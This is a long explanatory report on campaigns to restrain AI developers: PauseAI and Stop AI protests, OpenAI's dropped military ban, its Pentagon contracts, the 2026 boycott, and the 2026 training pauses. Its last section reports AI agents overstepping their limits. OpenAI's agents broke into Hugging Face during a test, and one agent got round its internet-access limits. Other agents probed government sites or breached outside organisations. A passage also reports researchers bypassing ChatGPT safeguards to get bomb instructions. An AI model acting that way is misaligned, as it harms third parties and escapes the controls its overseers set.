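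Chang did not mention the hunger strikes. She said some people had advocated a pause to give regulation and society time to catch up, and asked whether Hassabis would advocate one if he knew that every other company and every country would pause. "I think so," he said. He said he had long hoped that scientists would take the final steps towards human-level AI together in an international laboratory modelled on CERN, the European physics centre. But he added that a pause by one company, one nation or even the whole West would be no use unless the rest of the world agreed, at least on minimum standards, and that international cooperation was "a little bit tricky at the moment".

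This is close to what Trazzi had asked for, but weaker. Hassabis said what he would probably advocate in an ideal case, not what Google DeepMind would do. Chang's condition also covered every company and country, whereas Trazzi's covered only the major developers. Wright thought it was easy to say because nobody expected all the other players to agree soon.

Hassabis went further later in the year, proposing an American standards body that would receive new models 30 days before launch, according to Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI government oversight*. If the body found major risks, the leading laboratories could coordinate a slowdown. In September, when Amodei called for the industry to slow down, Hassabis wrote that "the direction is correct", according to Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. No public evidence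 connects these statements to the hunger strikes.

Fortune's *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (2026) reported that Hassabis left the post in August and became the company's chair. If he had given Trazzi a firm promise in January, his successor could have dropped it within the year.

### Whether radicals help moderates

Even if a blockade does not change OpenAI's conduct, it might still help PauseAI. Sociologists call the influence of a movement's more disruptive wing on its moderate wing the radical flank effect. Herbert Haines developed the idea in a 1984 study of donations to American civil rights organisations, which found that outside funding for moderate groups grew as black radicals became more prominent. The effect can help moderates if they look reasonable by comparison and politicians or companies prefer to deal with them, but it can also hurt them if the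 public judges the whole movement by its most extreme members.

"Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions" (2022), by Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg, reports two online experiments with 2,772 participants in all, one about animal rights and the other about climate change. All participants read the same description of a moderate group, but the description of a second group in the same movement varied. When the second group used radical tactics, participants saw the moderates as less radical and supported them more. A radical agenda alone did not have this effect.

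If that result holds for AI, Stop AI's call for a permanent ban does little to help PauseAI, and any benefit has to come from Stop AI's blockades. But the radical tactics in the experiments included property destruction and violence, which are far more extreme than a padlock and a sit-in. Participants also read about the groups one after the other, with the differences spelled out. Few newspaper readers could say how PauseAI differs from Stop AI, and the similar names make the two easier to confuse.

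Markus Ostarek, Brent Simpson, Cathy Rogers and James Ozden (2024) found a similar pattern in a study of real protests. They used surveys of 1,415 British adults before and after a week in November 2022 when the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25, the motorway around London. Support for Friends of the Earth, a much more conventional organisation, rose from about 50 to about 53 per cent. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth. The study had no comparison group that missed the news, so other events that month could explain part of the change.

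Three percentage points is a small gain for a week of national headlines, and Stop AI has never had that much coverage. Gazetteer SF was the only news outlet at the group's press conference on the morning Kaufmyn went to court. People who have never heard of Stop AI cannot view PauseAI more favourably by comparison with it.

The evidence on violence is less encouraging. "Do Contemporaneous Armed Challenges Affect the Outcomes of Mass Nonviolent Campaigns?" (Erica Chenoweth and Kurt Schock, 2015) examined 106 mainly nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that sought to overthrow a government, end an occupation or win independence, and found no general benefit from a simultaneous armed movement. There was some sign of harm, because armed struggle was associated with lower participation in the nonviolent campaign, and larger campaigns succeeded more often. Governments can use an insurgency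 to justify repression, which keeps ordinary people at home. That mechanism is less applicable to AI companies, which cannot repress anyone. The participation finding is more relevant, because PauseAI's plan depends on attracting people who would never join a violent movement.

None of these studies measured what companies conceded. A friendlier public would help PauseAI recruit and lobby, but OpenAI would lose nothing until the new supporters acted. Radicals can also help moderates when a target makes a deal with the moderates to get rid of the radicals, but only if the radicals are a serious problem for the target. No developer is known to have offered PauseAI anything to end Stop AI's blockades.

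### The lockdown and the attack

On 21 November 2025 OpenAI told staff at its San Francisco headquarters to shelter in place after callers told police that a man was threatening to go to the company's offices and murder people. The man, like Reichstadter, was a founder of Stop AI. According to Goldman, he had allegedly assaulted one of the group's leaders during an internal dispute in which he reportedly suggested abandoning nonviolence. He then disappeared. Stop AI says that it removed him in 2025 and that it has always been nonviolent.

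On 10 April 2026 someone tried to firebomb Altman's home in San Francisco. The man accused of the attack also allegedly went to OpenAI's headquarters, tried to smash its glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building. His known links to the campaign groups are slight. PauseAI says he joined its public chat server two years earlier and posted 34 messages, none of which explicitly called for violence, though in one he wrote that it was "time to actually act". Stop AI says he joined its public forum, asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting after being told that it would.

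Both groups condemned the attack and said he had never been a member. They had an obvious interest in distancing themselves from him, but no published evidence contradicts their accounts or shows that either group encouraged the attack or knew of it beforehand. Stop AI is more closely connected to the November threat because the man involved had helped found the group, although the dispute suggests that he disagreed with its leaders about violence.

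Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has long criticised both groups, told Goldman that talk of imminent extinction can radicalise anxious young followers even without a call to violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, thought people too easily confuse campaigners for regulation with extremists. He said it was wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of such groups, and warned that ignoring their concerns could breed resentment. Weiss-Blatt's explanation is plausible, but two cases are too few to show how often this happens. Altman and Amodei have given the same warnings, so if the rhetoric is dangerous, the campaigners are not its only source.

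The attack caused problems for the peaceful campaigners. Elmore was on her way to Washington for a demonstration and meetings with members of Congress when it happened, and ended up answering reporters' questions about a man she had never worked with. She said people had smeared her group. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, said some members were anxious about being associated with the attack, though she thought it made nonviolent organising more important, because organising gave people something else to do.

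No poll appears to have measured whether the attack turned the public against AI protest, but Trazzi's march in July drew at least as many people as the one in March, three weeks before the attack.

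## Criticism of OpenAI's removal of its military-use ban in 2024

OpenAI's usage policy, the set of rules that customers must follow, banned military use until 10 January 2024, when the company rewrote the policy and dropped the ban. Experts criticised the change in the press, and a month later protesters demanded that OpenAI stop working with the Pentagon. OpenAI never restored the ban, and in June 2025 it won a defence contract worth up to $200 million. A campaign against military work might have seemed more likely to succeed than one for a pause, because a developer loses far less by turning away military customers than by halting its training runs.

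### The old rule and the new one

Before the rewrite, OpenAI prohibited any "activity that has high risk of physical harm" and listed "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as separate examples. Afterwards, it told customers not to "use our service to harm yourself or others" and gave "develop or use weapons" as an example. The Decoder's *OpenAI no longer explicitly excludes the use of its AI systems* includes screenshots of both versions.

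OpenAI kept its restriction on weapons and broadened it slightly to cover using them as well as developing them. The change lifted the ban on other military work, such as translating documents, ordering spare parts, planning budgets and maintaining software. The Information suggested that the military could now use OpenAI's models to help analysts interpret data or to write code. In October 2024, OpenAI (2024) listed logistics, translation, summarising documents and studying how to reduce civilian harm among the uses it might support.

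Other uses are harder to classify. Suppose an intelligence analyst asks ChatGPT to summarise fifty reports on enemy positions, and an officer uses the summary to choose a target. The analyst has not developed or used a weapon, but the summary contributed to an attack. Whether that breaks a rule against harming others depends on how indirect a contribution OpenAI is willing to count. The old ban was easier to apply here because the analyst's work was plainly military.

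### OpenAI's two explanations

OpenAI did not announce that it had lifted the ban. The changelog entry for 10 January 2024 in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) mentions only clearer rules and more service-specific guidance. The public learned of the deletion two days later from The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”*.

OpenAI spokesperson Niko Felix first told The Intercept that the company wanted principles that were easy to remember and apply, because everyday users around the world could now build their own chatbots with its tools. He said that nobody, including the military, could use the technology to develop or use weapons, injure people or destroy property. But he declined to say whether the rule against harm banned all military use.

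In a later email, which The Intercept added to its article on 16 January, Felix gave a second reason: OpenAI wanted to pursue some national security work, such as creating cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. According to a fuller version of the statement quoted in Verdict, the tools were meant to protect open-source software that critical infrastructure depends on, and OpenAI said it was "not clear" whether the old policy would have allowed such work.

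The wish for a more readable policy explains why OpenAI shortened the text, but not why it removed "military and warfare", which is as easy to read as the "develop or use weapons" item it kept. The second explanation fits the change better, and it implies that the rewrite was more than a style edit. The Washington Times (2024) went further, reporting that OpenAI had rewritten its rules so that its work with the Defense Department could proceed.

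### The case for the change and the case against

OpenAI had some reason to call the old rule unclear. The rule listed "military and warfare" as an example of activity likely to cause physical harm, and software that finds security holes in a power company's systems does not obviously fit that description. A customer could read the rule as banning all work for a defence ministry or only work connected with fighting. OpenAI already had a project with DARPA, so it had to end the project, accept the uncertainty or change the rule.

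The Washington Times described another DARPA programme, whose researchers had bypassed ChatGPT's safeguards and got it to explain how to make a bomb. Such testing can help a developer find weaknesses, but it is hard to reconcile with a ban on military use.

Many military tasks are also harmless. Fox Walker, an analyst at the research company GlobalData, told Verdict that AI could assist military leaders with budgeting or non-lethal technology without hurting anyone or creating new weapons. Walker also listed military strategy, which is less clearly harmless. OpenAI later argued that democracies should lead in AI and could use it to protect people and deter adversaries. Someone who accepts that a country may defend itself has a reason to prefer limits on military use of AI to a ban.

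The old ban may also have had less effect than its wording implied. In 2023 OpenAI would not tell The Intercept whether it would enforce the rule against the Pentagon. Gizmodo's *Pentagon Reportedly Used Microsoft Workaround to Test OpenAI Models, Despite Ban* relays a Wired report, based on unnamed sources, that the Pentagon was experimenting with OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud service as early as 2023. If so, the critics were defending a rule that had not stopped the military from using the models.

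Critics still thought the ban was worth defending. Heidy Khlaaf, then engineering director at the security firm Trail of Bits, had written a 2022 paper with OpenAI researchers that warned about military use. She told The Intercept that OpenAI had replaced a clear prohibition with an emphasis on flexibility and compliance with the law. Much of warfare is lawful, so a customer can obey the law and still do what the old rule was meant to prevent. The Pentagon later asked OpenAI to allow "all lawful uses", according to Semafor's *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT*. Khlaaf also expected language models' biases and false statements to make military operations less precise and harm more civilians.

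Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute thought the timing of the removal was notable, given the use of AI to target civilians in Gaza. She found the policy's remaining language vague and wondered how OpenAI meant to enforce it.

OpenAI's narrower rule forbade only weapons. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, said this would let the company support the systems around weapons, including those that commanders use to direct a battle, and still claim to have nothing to do with weapons. She said such a claim would be disingenuous because a weapon is part of the system that directs it.

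Khlaaf's worry about accuracy is much more serious when AI is used to choose a target than when it is used for a budget. The Pentagon partly shared this worry. In November 2023 Kathleen Hicks, the deputy defence secretary, said her department had found more than 180 uses for generative AI, but that most commercial systems were not yet mature enough to meet its ethical principles.

OpenAI could have kept the ban and added an exception for defensive cybersecurity and safety testing. That would have settled whether its work with DARPA was allowed without opening the rest of the military market. The company has not publicly explained why it chose the wider change, though a plausible reason is that it wanted the military business it later took on.

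### The protest of 12 February

The experts who criticised the change in January were answering a reporter's questions and made no specific demand of OpenAI. PauseAI made one jointly with No AGI, a small group that opposed building human-level AI even if it could be done safely.

The two groups called a protest at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters for late afternoon on Monday 12 February, when employees would be going home. PauseAI (2024) demanded that the company end its relationship with the Pentagon and take no military clients. It argued that a company whose ethical limits "can be revised out of convenience" could not be trusted. It also repeated its call for OpenAI to stop developing more powerful AI.

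Dozens of people protested outside OpenAI's office and pleaded with its engineers to quit, according to VentureBeat's *Protesters gather outside OpenAI office opposing military AI and AGI*. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US said she would be very happy if the company ended its military ties, but her group wanted a global, indefinite pause. She saw the deleted rule as one of several broken assurances. In June 2023 Sam Altman had boasted that OpenAI's board could fire him, and that November it tried and failed. Elmore asked what purpose the company's policies served "if they don't actually restrict OpenAI from doing anything they want".

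That is a good argument for outside regulation, and it connects the two demands. Combining them still had disadvantages. An engineer who disliked the Pentagon work but believed in the rest of her job might have signed a petition against that work, but would probably have walked past people asking her to resign. Peace activists with no opinion on superhuman AI had less reason to come. And OpenAI could not have satisfied the protesters by giving up military customers, because they would still have wanted the pause.

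The military demand was the easier one to grant because OpenAI could have acted without waiting for any rival and had little military revenue to lose at the time.

OpenAI made no known concession, and the relationship that the protesters wanted to end was still in place eight months after their protest. In its October 2024 statement, the company listed its collaboration with DARPA first among its examples of national security work that suited its mission.

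### From cybersecurity to drone defence

Lazzaro (2024) reported in *OpenAI is quietly pitching its products to the U.S. military* that OpenAI was seeking more military business by the autumn of 2024. On 4 December, OpenAI announced a partnership with Anduril, which makes weapons and military software. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Partners With Anduril to Build AI for Anti-Drone Systems* (2024) called it OpenAI's most significant push into defence so far.

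The two companies planned to combine OpenAI's models with Anduril's equipment to protect American and allied forces from drones. Axios' *OpenAI, Anduril partner on AI drone-defense plan* (2024) reports that the companies would train the models on Anduril's data about drone threats and operations. They aimed to help those forces "detect, assess and respond to potentially lethal aerial threats in real-time", according to the announcement reprinted in ASDNews' *Anduril Partners with OpenAI to Advance US AI Leadership* (2024).

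This was hard to reconcile with OpenAI's description of its own rules. Six weeks earlier, the company had written that its usage policies prohibited anyone from using its technology to destroy property or develop weapons. A system that helps shoot down a drone helps destroy property, and most people would call the interceptor a weapon. OpenAI may have reasoned that its models would only spot and assess the drones, or that protecting soldiers from an unmanned aircraft harms nobody. Both arguments are defensible. The first relies on separating a weapon from the system around it, as Suchman had predicted eleven months before.

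Some employees raised the problem on an internal discussion forum within hours. The Washington Post saw their messages, and The Decoder's *OpenAI leadership defends military use of AI against internal criticism* (2024) summarises its report. Employees asked how OpenAI could prevent anyone from using the technology against crewed aircraft. One accused the company of playing down the implications of working with a weapons manufacturer, and another worried about its reputation.

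Extracts in Slashdot's *OpenAI Partners with Anduril, Leaving Some Employees Concerned Over Militarization of AI* show that staff were divided over the deal. One employee objected that even defensive uses would militarise AI, and noted that Skynet, the murderous computer system in the *Terminator* films, began as an air defence system. Others supported the deal and were grateful that they could discuss it.

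Executives answered that the work was purely defensive. They added that democratically elected governments should have the best technology because authoritarian ones would not hold back. Some employees replied that the United States had sold weapons to authoritarian allies. OpenAI said its policy team had vetted the project, and it planned more sessions to hear employees' views on national security work. The partnership went ahead, and there is no report of employees threatening to resign over it.

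The Washington Times (2025) reported on 3 June that OpenAI's head of federal partnerships, Katrina Mulligan, was working on projects with the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. On 16 June the Pentagon announced a one-year agreement under which OpenAI would build prototypes for "warfighting and enterprise domains". There were twelve bidders, according to McKay's *OpenAI Awarded $200M US Defense Contract, Announces OpenAI for Government*. Quartz's *OpenAI just got a $200 million U.S. defense contract* describes the agreement as the company's first formal contract with the Pentagon, with possible uses from military health care to cyber defence.

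Quantilus' *OpenAI wins $200 million US defense contract* (2025) describes the $200 million as a ceiling on what the Pentagon could spend, though news reports often gave it as the contract's price.

OpenAI said the contract required the Defense Department to follow OpenAI's usage policies, which still banned weapons development, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI lands $200 million Pentagon contract to develop AI for national security*. How much this requirement restricts the department depends on how OpenAI interprets the policies, as the Anduril project had shown.

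Enforcement may also depend on how the models behave. The Intercept (2026) reported in September on contract papers that called for OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates", meaning they would rarely decline a request. A Pentagon spokesperson responded that the phrase did not appear in any active contract with OpenAI. If a model seldom refuses, enforcement depends more on people noticing a forbidden use and stopping it.

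### How the policy changed afterwards

OpenAI later restored some restrictions on military work, but not the ban. Its *Usage policies* (2025), in force from 29 October 2025, prohibited buying weapons as well as developing or using them, and prohibited national security or intelligence uses that OpenAI had not reviewed and approved. The old rule had excluded the Pentagon as a customer, whereas the new one let OpenAI decide case by case, without giving outsiders a say.

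| In force from | Weapons | Other military work |
|---|---|---|
| Before 10 January 2024 | No development | Banned as "military and warfare" |
| 10 January 2024 | No development or use | No specific rule; general ban on harming others |
| 29 October 2025 | No development, procurement or use | National security uses need OpenAI's approval |
| 20 November 2026 | Same ban, but OpenAI may grant partners exceptions to some of its rules | Approval still needed, under the principles of July 2026 |

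The principles in the last row, which OpenAI announced on 8 July 2026, show how far the company's position had changed. OpenAI refuses to support mass domestic surveillance, but it does not categorically rule out offensive operations or help with targeting. It requires "appropriate human judgment" over the use of force, but a person need not approve every action. People may instead decide in advance what type of target a system can attack, where and for how long.

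OpenAI did become more open about its revisions. It published the November 2026 rules a month before they took effect, with a summary in *We're updating our Usage Policies* (2026), and a copy of the 2025 rules is dated almost four weeks before they took effect. It gave no advance notice of the January 2024 revision. No public evidence connects this change to the critics who objected to the quiet deletion, though they might claim some credit for it.

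### Why nobody could make OpenAI keep the ban

A usage policy binds a developer's customers but not the developer, which can rewrite it at any time. OpenAI's changelog lists ten revisions between February 2021 and the one that removed the military ban. No law required the ban, and no contract gave an outsider the right to enforce it. OpenAI itself seems to regard such policies as a limited safeguard. Its *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) distinguished the company's approach from that of laboratories that relied mainly on usage policies.

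The critics also learned of the change only after OpenAI had made it. A company can drop a proposal without much embarrassment, but to restore the ban after 12 January, OpenAI would have had to reverse a published decision under pressure and explain what would happen to the DARPA project. With a few weeks' notice, opponents could at least have looked for employees and customers who shared their objection before the company committed itself.

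No organised group of customers backed the critics in 2024. Few businesses that used ChatGPT had a commercial reason to object, since the new rule took nothing away from them. About 833,000 subscribers paying $20 a month would have had to cancel for a year to cost OpenAI $200 million in revenue, the most its later defence contract could bring in.

The Pentagon wanted to buy generative AI and had set up a task force on it in August 2023, five months before OpenAI changed its rules. Restoring the ban became harder for OpenAI as the months passed. At the time of the February protest, OpenAI would have given up mainly the prospect of military sales. After the Anduril partnership and the contract, it would also have had to break agreements and disappoint a powerful customer.

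OpenAI's employees were in the best position to resist. Two months before OpenAI removed the ban, most of them had threatened to leave unless the board brought Altman back. No comparable group defended the military ban, and the objections in December 2024 stayed internal.

Google's employees had gone much further in 2018, when the company was helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage under Project Maven. About 4,000 employees signed a letter asking Google to cancel the work and promise never to build technology for war, and about a dozen resigned. That June Google said it would not renew the contract, and it published principles that included a pledge not to develop AI for weapons. The employees were opposing a specific contract with an end date, and rivals were eager to hire anyone who might leave. The contract was also small, reportedly worth about $9 million at first, though Google hoped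 for much more.

Even that success was limited. Google kept selling other services to the military, and Palantir, a data analysis company that works for armed forces and intelligence agencies, took up work on Maven. In February 2025, Google removed the weapons pledge from its principles.

By then Anthropic and Meta had also changed their policies to allow military use, according to the Washington Post's report on the Anduril dispute, as quoted by Slashdot. In mid-2024 Anthropic had made exceptions that let selected government agencies use its models to analyse foreign intelligence. In November 2024 Meta opened its Llama models, whose terms had forbidden military use, to American defence agencies and their contractors. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts with the same $200 million ceiling as OpenAI's.

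OpenAI changed its policy before any of these rivals, so their decisions cannot explain its own. Their decisions did make the change harder to reverse, because a customer who left OpenAI over its military work had fewer alternatives. The rivals kept some limits, and Anthropic's general usage policy, for instance, still forbids customers to develop or design weapons. But by the end of 2025 no leading American developer refused military customers altogether, so OpenAI would have been the only one if it had restored its ban.

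## Two comparisons from 2026: OpenAI's Pentagon contract and the training pauses

In February 2026 OpenAI faced a second backlash over military work. This time it made some concessions, rewording a new Pentagon contract three days after announcing it. Later that year OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training. Campaigners had wanted restraint in both areas for years, so their earlier efforts may have lacked whatever was different in 2026.

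### The terms Anthropic refused

The American military was already using Anthropic's model Claude when the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, demanded that the company drop two limits on its use. Anthropic's contracts had never covered mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. The Pentagon was threatening to cancel the company's contract by 27 February. On 26 February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered that the company "cannot in good conscience accede" (Fortune, 2026).

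Amodei was not refusing all military work. Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* reports that his stated objection to autonomous weapons was that Claude was not yet reliable enough to operate them, and that Anthropic had recently entered a Pentagon contest for drone swarms.

On Friday 27 February, hours after those talks broke down, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply its models for the Pentagon's classified systems. OpenAI said the models could not be used for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. But the contract also allowed "all lawful purposes", and the clauses OpenAI published mostly tied the limits to existing law. The weapons clause, for example, barred a model from independently directing a weapon only where law, regulation or department policy required human control.

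OpenAI relied more on how it would supply the models. They would run only in the cloud, not on a drone or any other device. OpenAI would control the safety software around them, and its own security-cleared staff would be involved. The company argued that a fully autonomous weapon would need the model on board. It also said the contract referred to the laws and policies in force at the time, so a later government could not loosen the limits by changing them. These could be real restrictions, but outsiders had only extracts from the contract and could not check how OpenAI applied it.

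### Customers with somewhere to go

A boycott of ChatGPT was already under way for a different reason. TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* traces it to public records showing that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to MAGA Inc., a fund that supports President Trump. Dozens of young, left-leaning activists launched QuitGPT in late January. By 12 February, more than 17,000 people had signed up on its website, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI users are cancelling their subscriptions after a co-founder's shocking donation*. The sociologist Dana Fisher said a small wave of cancellations rarely sways a company, but a large enough one can put it under pressure.

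The Pentagon agreement brought a much larger wave of users leaving ChatGPT. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026), published within days, gives the best figures, which are estimates by the market research firm Sensor Tower. On Saturday 28 February, Americans deleted the ChatGPT app almost four times as often as on the day before. From then until 3 March, daily uninstalls averaged three times the previous month's level. Claude rose from 124th place in Apple's American app store a month earlier to first that Saturday, and on Monday 2 March it had more American downloads than ChatGPT for the first time.

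| Sensor Tower estimate, United States | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads on 28 February, against the day before | Down 13% | Up 51% |
| Daily users on 28 February, against the day before | Down 13% | Up 5% |
| Website visits on 1 March, against a week earlier | Down 17% | Up 6% |

The damage was smaller than the headlines about uninstalls suggested. Lee gives the percentage rise in uninstalls but not their number, and deleting the app does not cancel a subscription. ChatGPT's daily American users were down only 2 per cent on the week before, and its mobile audience was still 60 times as large as Claude's.

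QuitGPT's own totals are much larger and much less reliable. In early March it claimed more than 2.5 million participants, but KTVU's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026) explains that this included people who had only pledged to stop using ChatGPT or shared news of the boycott. The organisers gave a higher total in *Raving Against the Machine*, an interview that Psst.org, a nonprofit that helps tech workers disclose information, published without verifying their claims. They put participation at 4.5 million, estimated that they had directly caused over 200,000 cancellations, and claimed to have cut OpenAI's market value by $1.5 billion, although the company had no publicly traded shares.

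If the 200,000 cancellations were real and each person had been paying $20 a month, OpenAI would have lost $48 million a year. That is about a fifth of one per cent of its annualised revenue, which Platformer put at $25 billion at the end of February. The company kept growing despite the boycott. TechSpot reported in *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (2026) that ChatGPT had a billion monthly app users by June, 62 per cent more than a year before. Claude's users had increased by 640 per cent from a far smaller base.

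But on the first weekend of the backlash, nobody at OpenAI could know how it would end. Managers could see uninstalls multiplying, a rival at the top of the app store and thousands of questions addressed to Altman on X. OpenAI was also choosing law firms to prepare for a stock market listing, so it was a bad time to appear to be losing customers.

### Pressure from staff

At the same time, employees objected in an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", which urged the leaders of Google and OpenAI to refuse the two uses that Anthropic had refused. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic* reported an early count of over 450 signatures, almost 400 of them from Google, which leaves only about 50 or 60 from OpenAI. On 10 March, Fortune (2026) reported that the total had reached nearly 900 and that employees of the two companies had filed a court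 brief supporting Anthropic.

At least one person, Caitlin Kalinowski, resigned from OpenAI on principle over the agreement. She had led the company's hardware and robotics work. She accepted that AI had a role in national security but, according to WBHM's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal*, thought OpenAI had announced the agreement before sufficiently defining the safeguards.

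In a leaked memo, Amodei wrote that OpenAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms mainly because it cared about "placating employees", and he called its safeguards mostly theatre. He soon apologised for the tone and said the memo was out of date. He was also a competitor who had just lost the Pentagon's business, so the memo is weak evidence of what OpenAI's managers were thinking.

Staff signatures alone do not seem to be enough to change a developer's conduct. Fortune (2026) reported in May that about a thousand people had signed a letter to Google's management against military use of its technology, after Google made its own deal with the Pentagon. That is a quarter of the number who signed against Project Maven in 2018. One person told Fortune that since Maven, Google had closed its internal social network and many internal mailing lists, which made it harder for employees to organise.

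The street protest came too late to explain OpenAI's first concession. QuitGPT's supporters gathered outside the company's San Francisco headquarters on 3 March, the day after OpenAI published its new wording. Platformer counted about three dozen people and Futurism about 50. Many complained about issues that had little to do with the Pentagon, including data centres' water use, job losses and billionaires. The protesters may have added to the pressure for further changes, because Platformer reported that week that OpenAI had gone back to the Pentagon to seek more safeguards.

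### What the new wording changed

Altman himself approached Emil Michael, the Pentagon's undersecretary for research and engineering, to rework the contract, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). On Monday 2 March OpenAI published two additional clauses. Axios' sources said both sides had agreed to them but had not yet formally signed them.

The original contract had ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. Data brokers sell records of where people's phones have been, which websites they have visited and what they spend. Because anyone can buy these records, the Pentagon could have argued under that wording that they were not private, and used OpenAI's models to search them for, say, everyone who had attended a particular demonstration.

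The new clauses closed much of that gap. They prohibited intentional domestic surveillance of Americans and recorded the department's understanding that this covered deliberate tracking or monitoring with "commercially acquired" personal data. OpenAI also reported an assurance that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use its services without a new agreement.

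Lawyers disagreed about how much protection this gave, and they had only a few published paragraphs to judge by. Charlie Bullock thought it significantly improved protection against surveillance. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law at George Washington University, also thought it better, but said the government could "drive a truck through" the word "intentionally". For instance, an agency may target a foreigner, collect messages Americans sent him, and search those messages later. It could then say it never intended to watch the Americans.

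Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, found other gaps in the wording. "Tracking" and "monitoring" could mean watching someone over time, which would not cover a single query about who visited a certain mosque and then booked a flight. He also noticed that the second clause stated what the department "understands" instead of forbidding the conduct. OpenAI's remedy for a breach was to end the contract, but Tillipman pointed out that a government contractor usually cannot simply do that when the government breaks the terms.

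The amendment did not change the clause on autonomous weapons, and Futurism noted that Altman's statement on the amendment did not mention these weapons. OpenAI had argued that a model in the cloud cannot power a fully autonomous weapon. Such a model can still help a person choose targets, however, and OpenAI's July 2026 principles did not rule that out.

Even with these gaps, this is the clearest concession to outside pressure in any of the cases so far. OpenAI acted within three days, and Altman admitted, first in a message to employees and then on X, that the announcement had "looked opportunistic and sloppy". But customers, employees, journalists and a rival were all pressing him that weekend, and no public record shows which mattered most.

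### The difference from 2024

Critics had also objected to OpenAI's military work in January 2024, but they won no concessions. OpenAI had a rival selling a similar product in both years. In 2024, a customer who disliked the deletion of the military ban could have moved to Claude, but Anthropic had not taken a public stand on the issue and nobody was organising customers to leave. By the end of February 2026, Anthropic had publicly refused the Pentagon, and QuitGPT had been urging people to cancel for a month. Hirschman's point about exit applies here, because a customer who wanted a company to refuse those two uses could now find one that had.

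OpenAI could also easily give the critics part of what they wanted. In 2024, PauseAI and No AGI had asked it to give up military customers altogether. The most damaging complaint in 2026 was about surveillance of Americans, which a few sentences could address. A Pentagon official told Axios that the dispute was never about mass surveillance, and officials insisted they had no intention of spying on Americans. If so, the department lost little by putting that in writing, and it presumably wanted to keep OpenAI as a replacement after falling out with Anthropic. On Luders's theory, a target accommodates its critics when disruption costs are high and concession costs are low, as they were here.

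OpenAI conceded far less on the demands that would have required it to give up more. To end its boycott, QuitGPT required OpenAI to refuse mass surveillance and lethal autonomous weapons, and OpenAI's executives to stop donating to Trump and to political funds backed by technology companies. The amendment met part of the first condition and did not address the second. OpenAI also kept the contract, so anyone who wanted it to stop all military work was no better off than in 2024.

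Withdrawing would have been dangerous, as Anthropic's experience showed. In March the government declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label it had previously used only for foreign adversaries, and Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave military contractors six months to stop using its products. The government applied the label under two separate laws, and Anthropic challenged both decisions. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that a California court threw out one decision in August as unconstitutional retaliation, but an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one at the end of September. Anthropic was contesting that ruling in mid-November.

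Refusing had brought Anthropic customers, but the Pentagon could punish a developer for refusing in a way that no boycott could match. OpenAI already knew of the Pentagon's threats when it chose to amend the agreement rather than abandon it.

### A break-in and several pauses

The second episode began with an accident in July 2026. During a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's agents (AI models that carry out tasks on their own) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

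| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its agents were responsible |
| 28 July | More than 1,100 employees of AI companies publish "Pacing the Frontier" |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some training of its latest models |
| 31 August | Anthropic says it has paused some higher-risk training for several weeks |
| 12 September | Amodei publishes "We Must Pace the Frontier" |
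| By 25 September | OpenAI announces a second, broader pause |
| 28 September | The Wall Street Journal reports that OpenAI has shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra |

OpenAI's August pause covered reinforcement learning for models it intended to deploy. In this stage of training, a model tries tasks and receives rewards for doing them well. OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. In a narrower pause, Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and stopped using some of the riskier simulated environments in which its models practise tasks.

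OpenAI's announcement in September went further but was ambiguous. The company said it was pausing "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. Inference means running a finished model, and tool use means letting it operate other software. News agencies reported this as a pause in training the latest models, though the sentence could also mean that training without tools would continue. As of early October, OpenAI had said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

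The companies attributed these decisions to their own failures. According to Axios, Altman said the Hugging Face breach was the first he had experienced "viscerally" and that it had forced OpenAI to pause training. In its account of the September pause, OpenAI described an agent that had got round limits on its internet access during a training run. The Associated Press connected the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. GPT-6.1 Astra had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Anthropic had disclosed in July that its models had also breached three outside organisations during badly configured tests.

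In his essay about the whole industry, Amodei wrote that AI was starting to improve itself by taking over work on the next generation of models. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside the companies, an agreement among developers on the pace of progress, and cooperation between governments. Anthropic unilaterally committed to the first step, and Altman promised to match it. Neither man promised to stop training if the other did.

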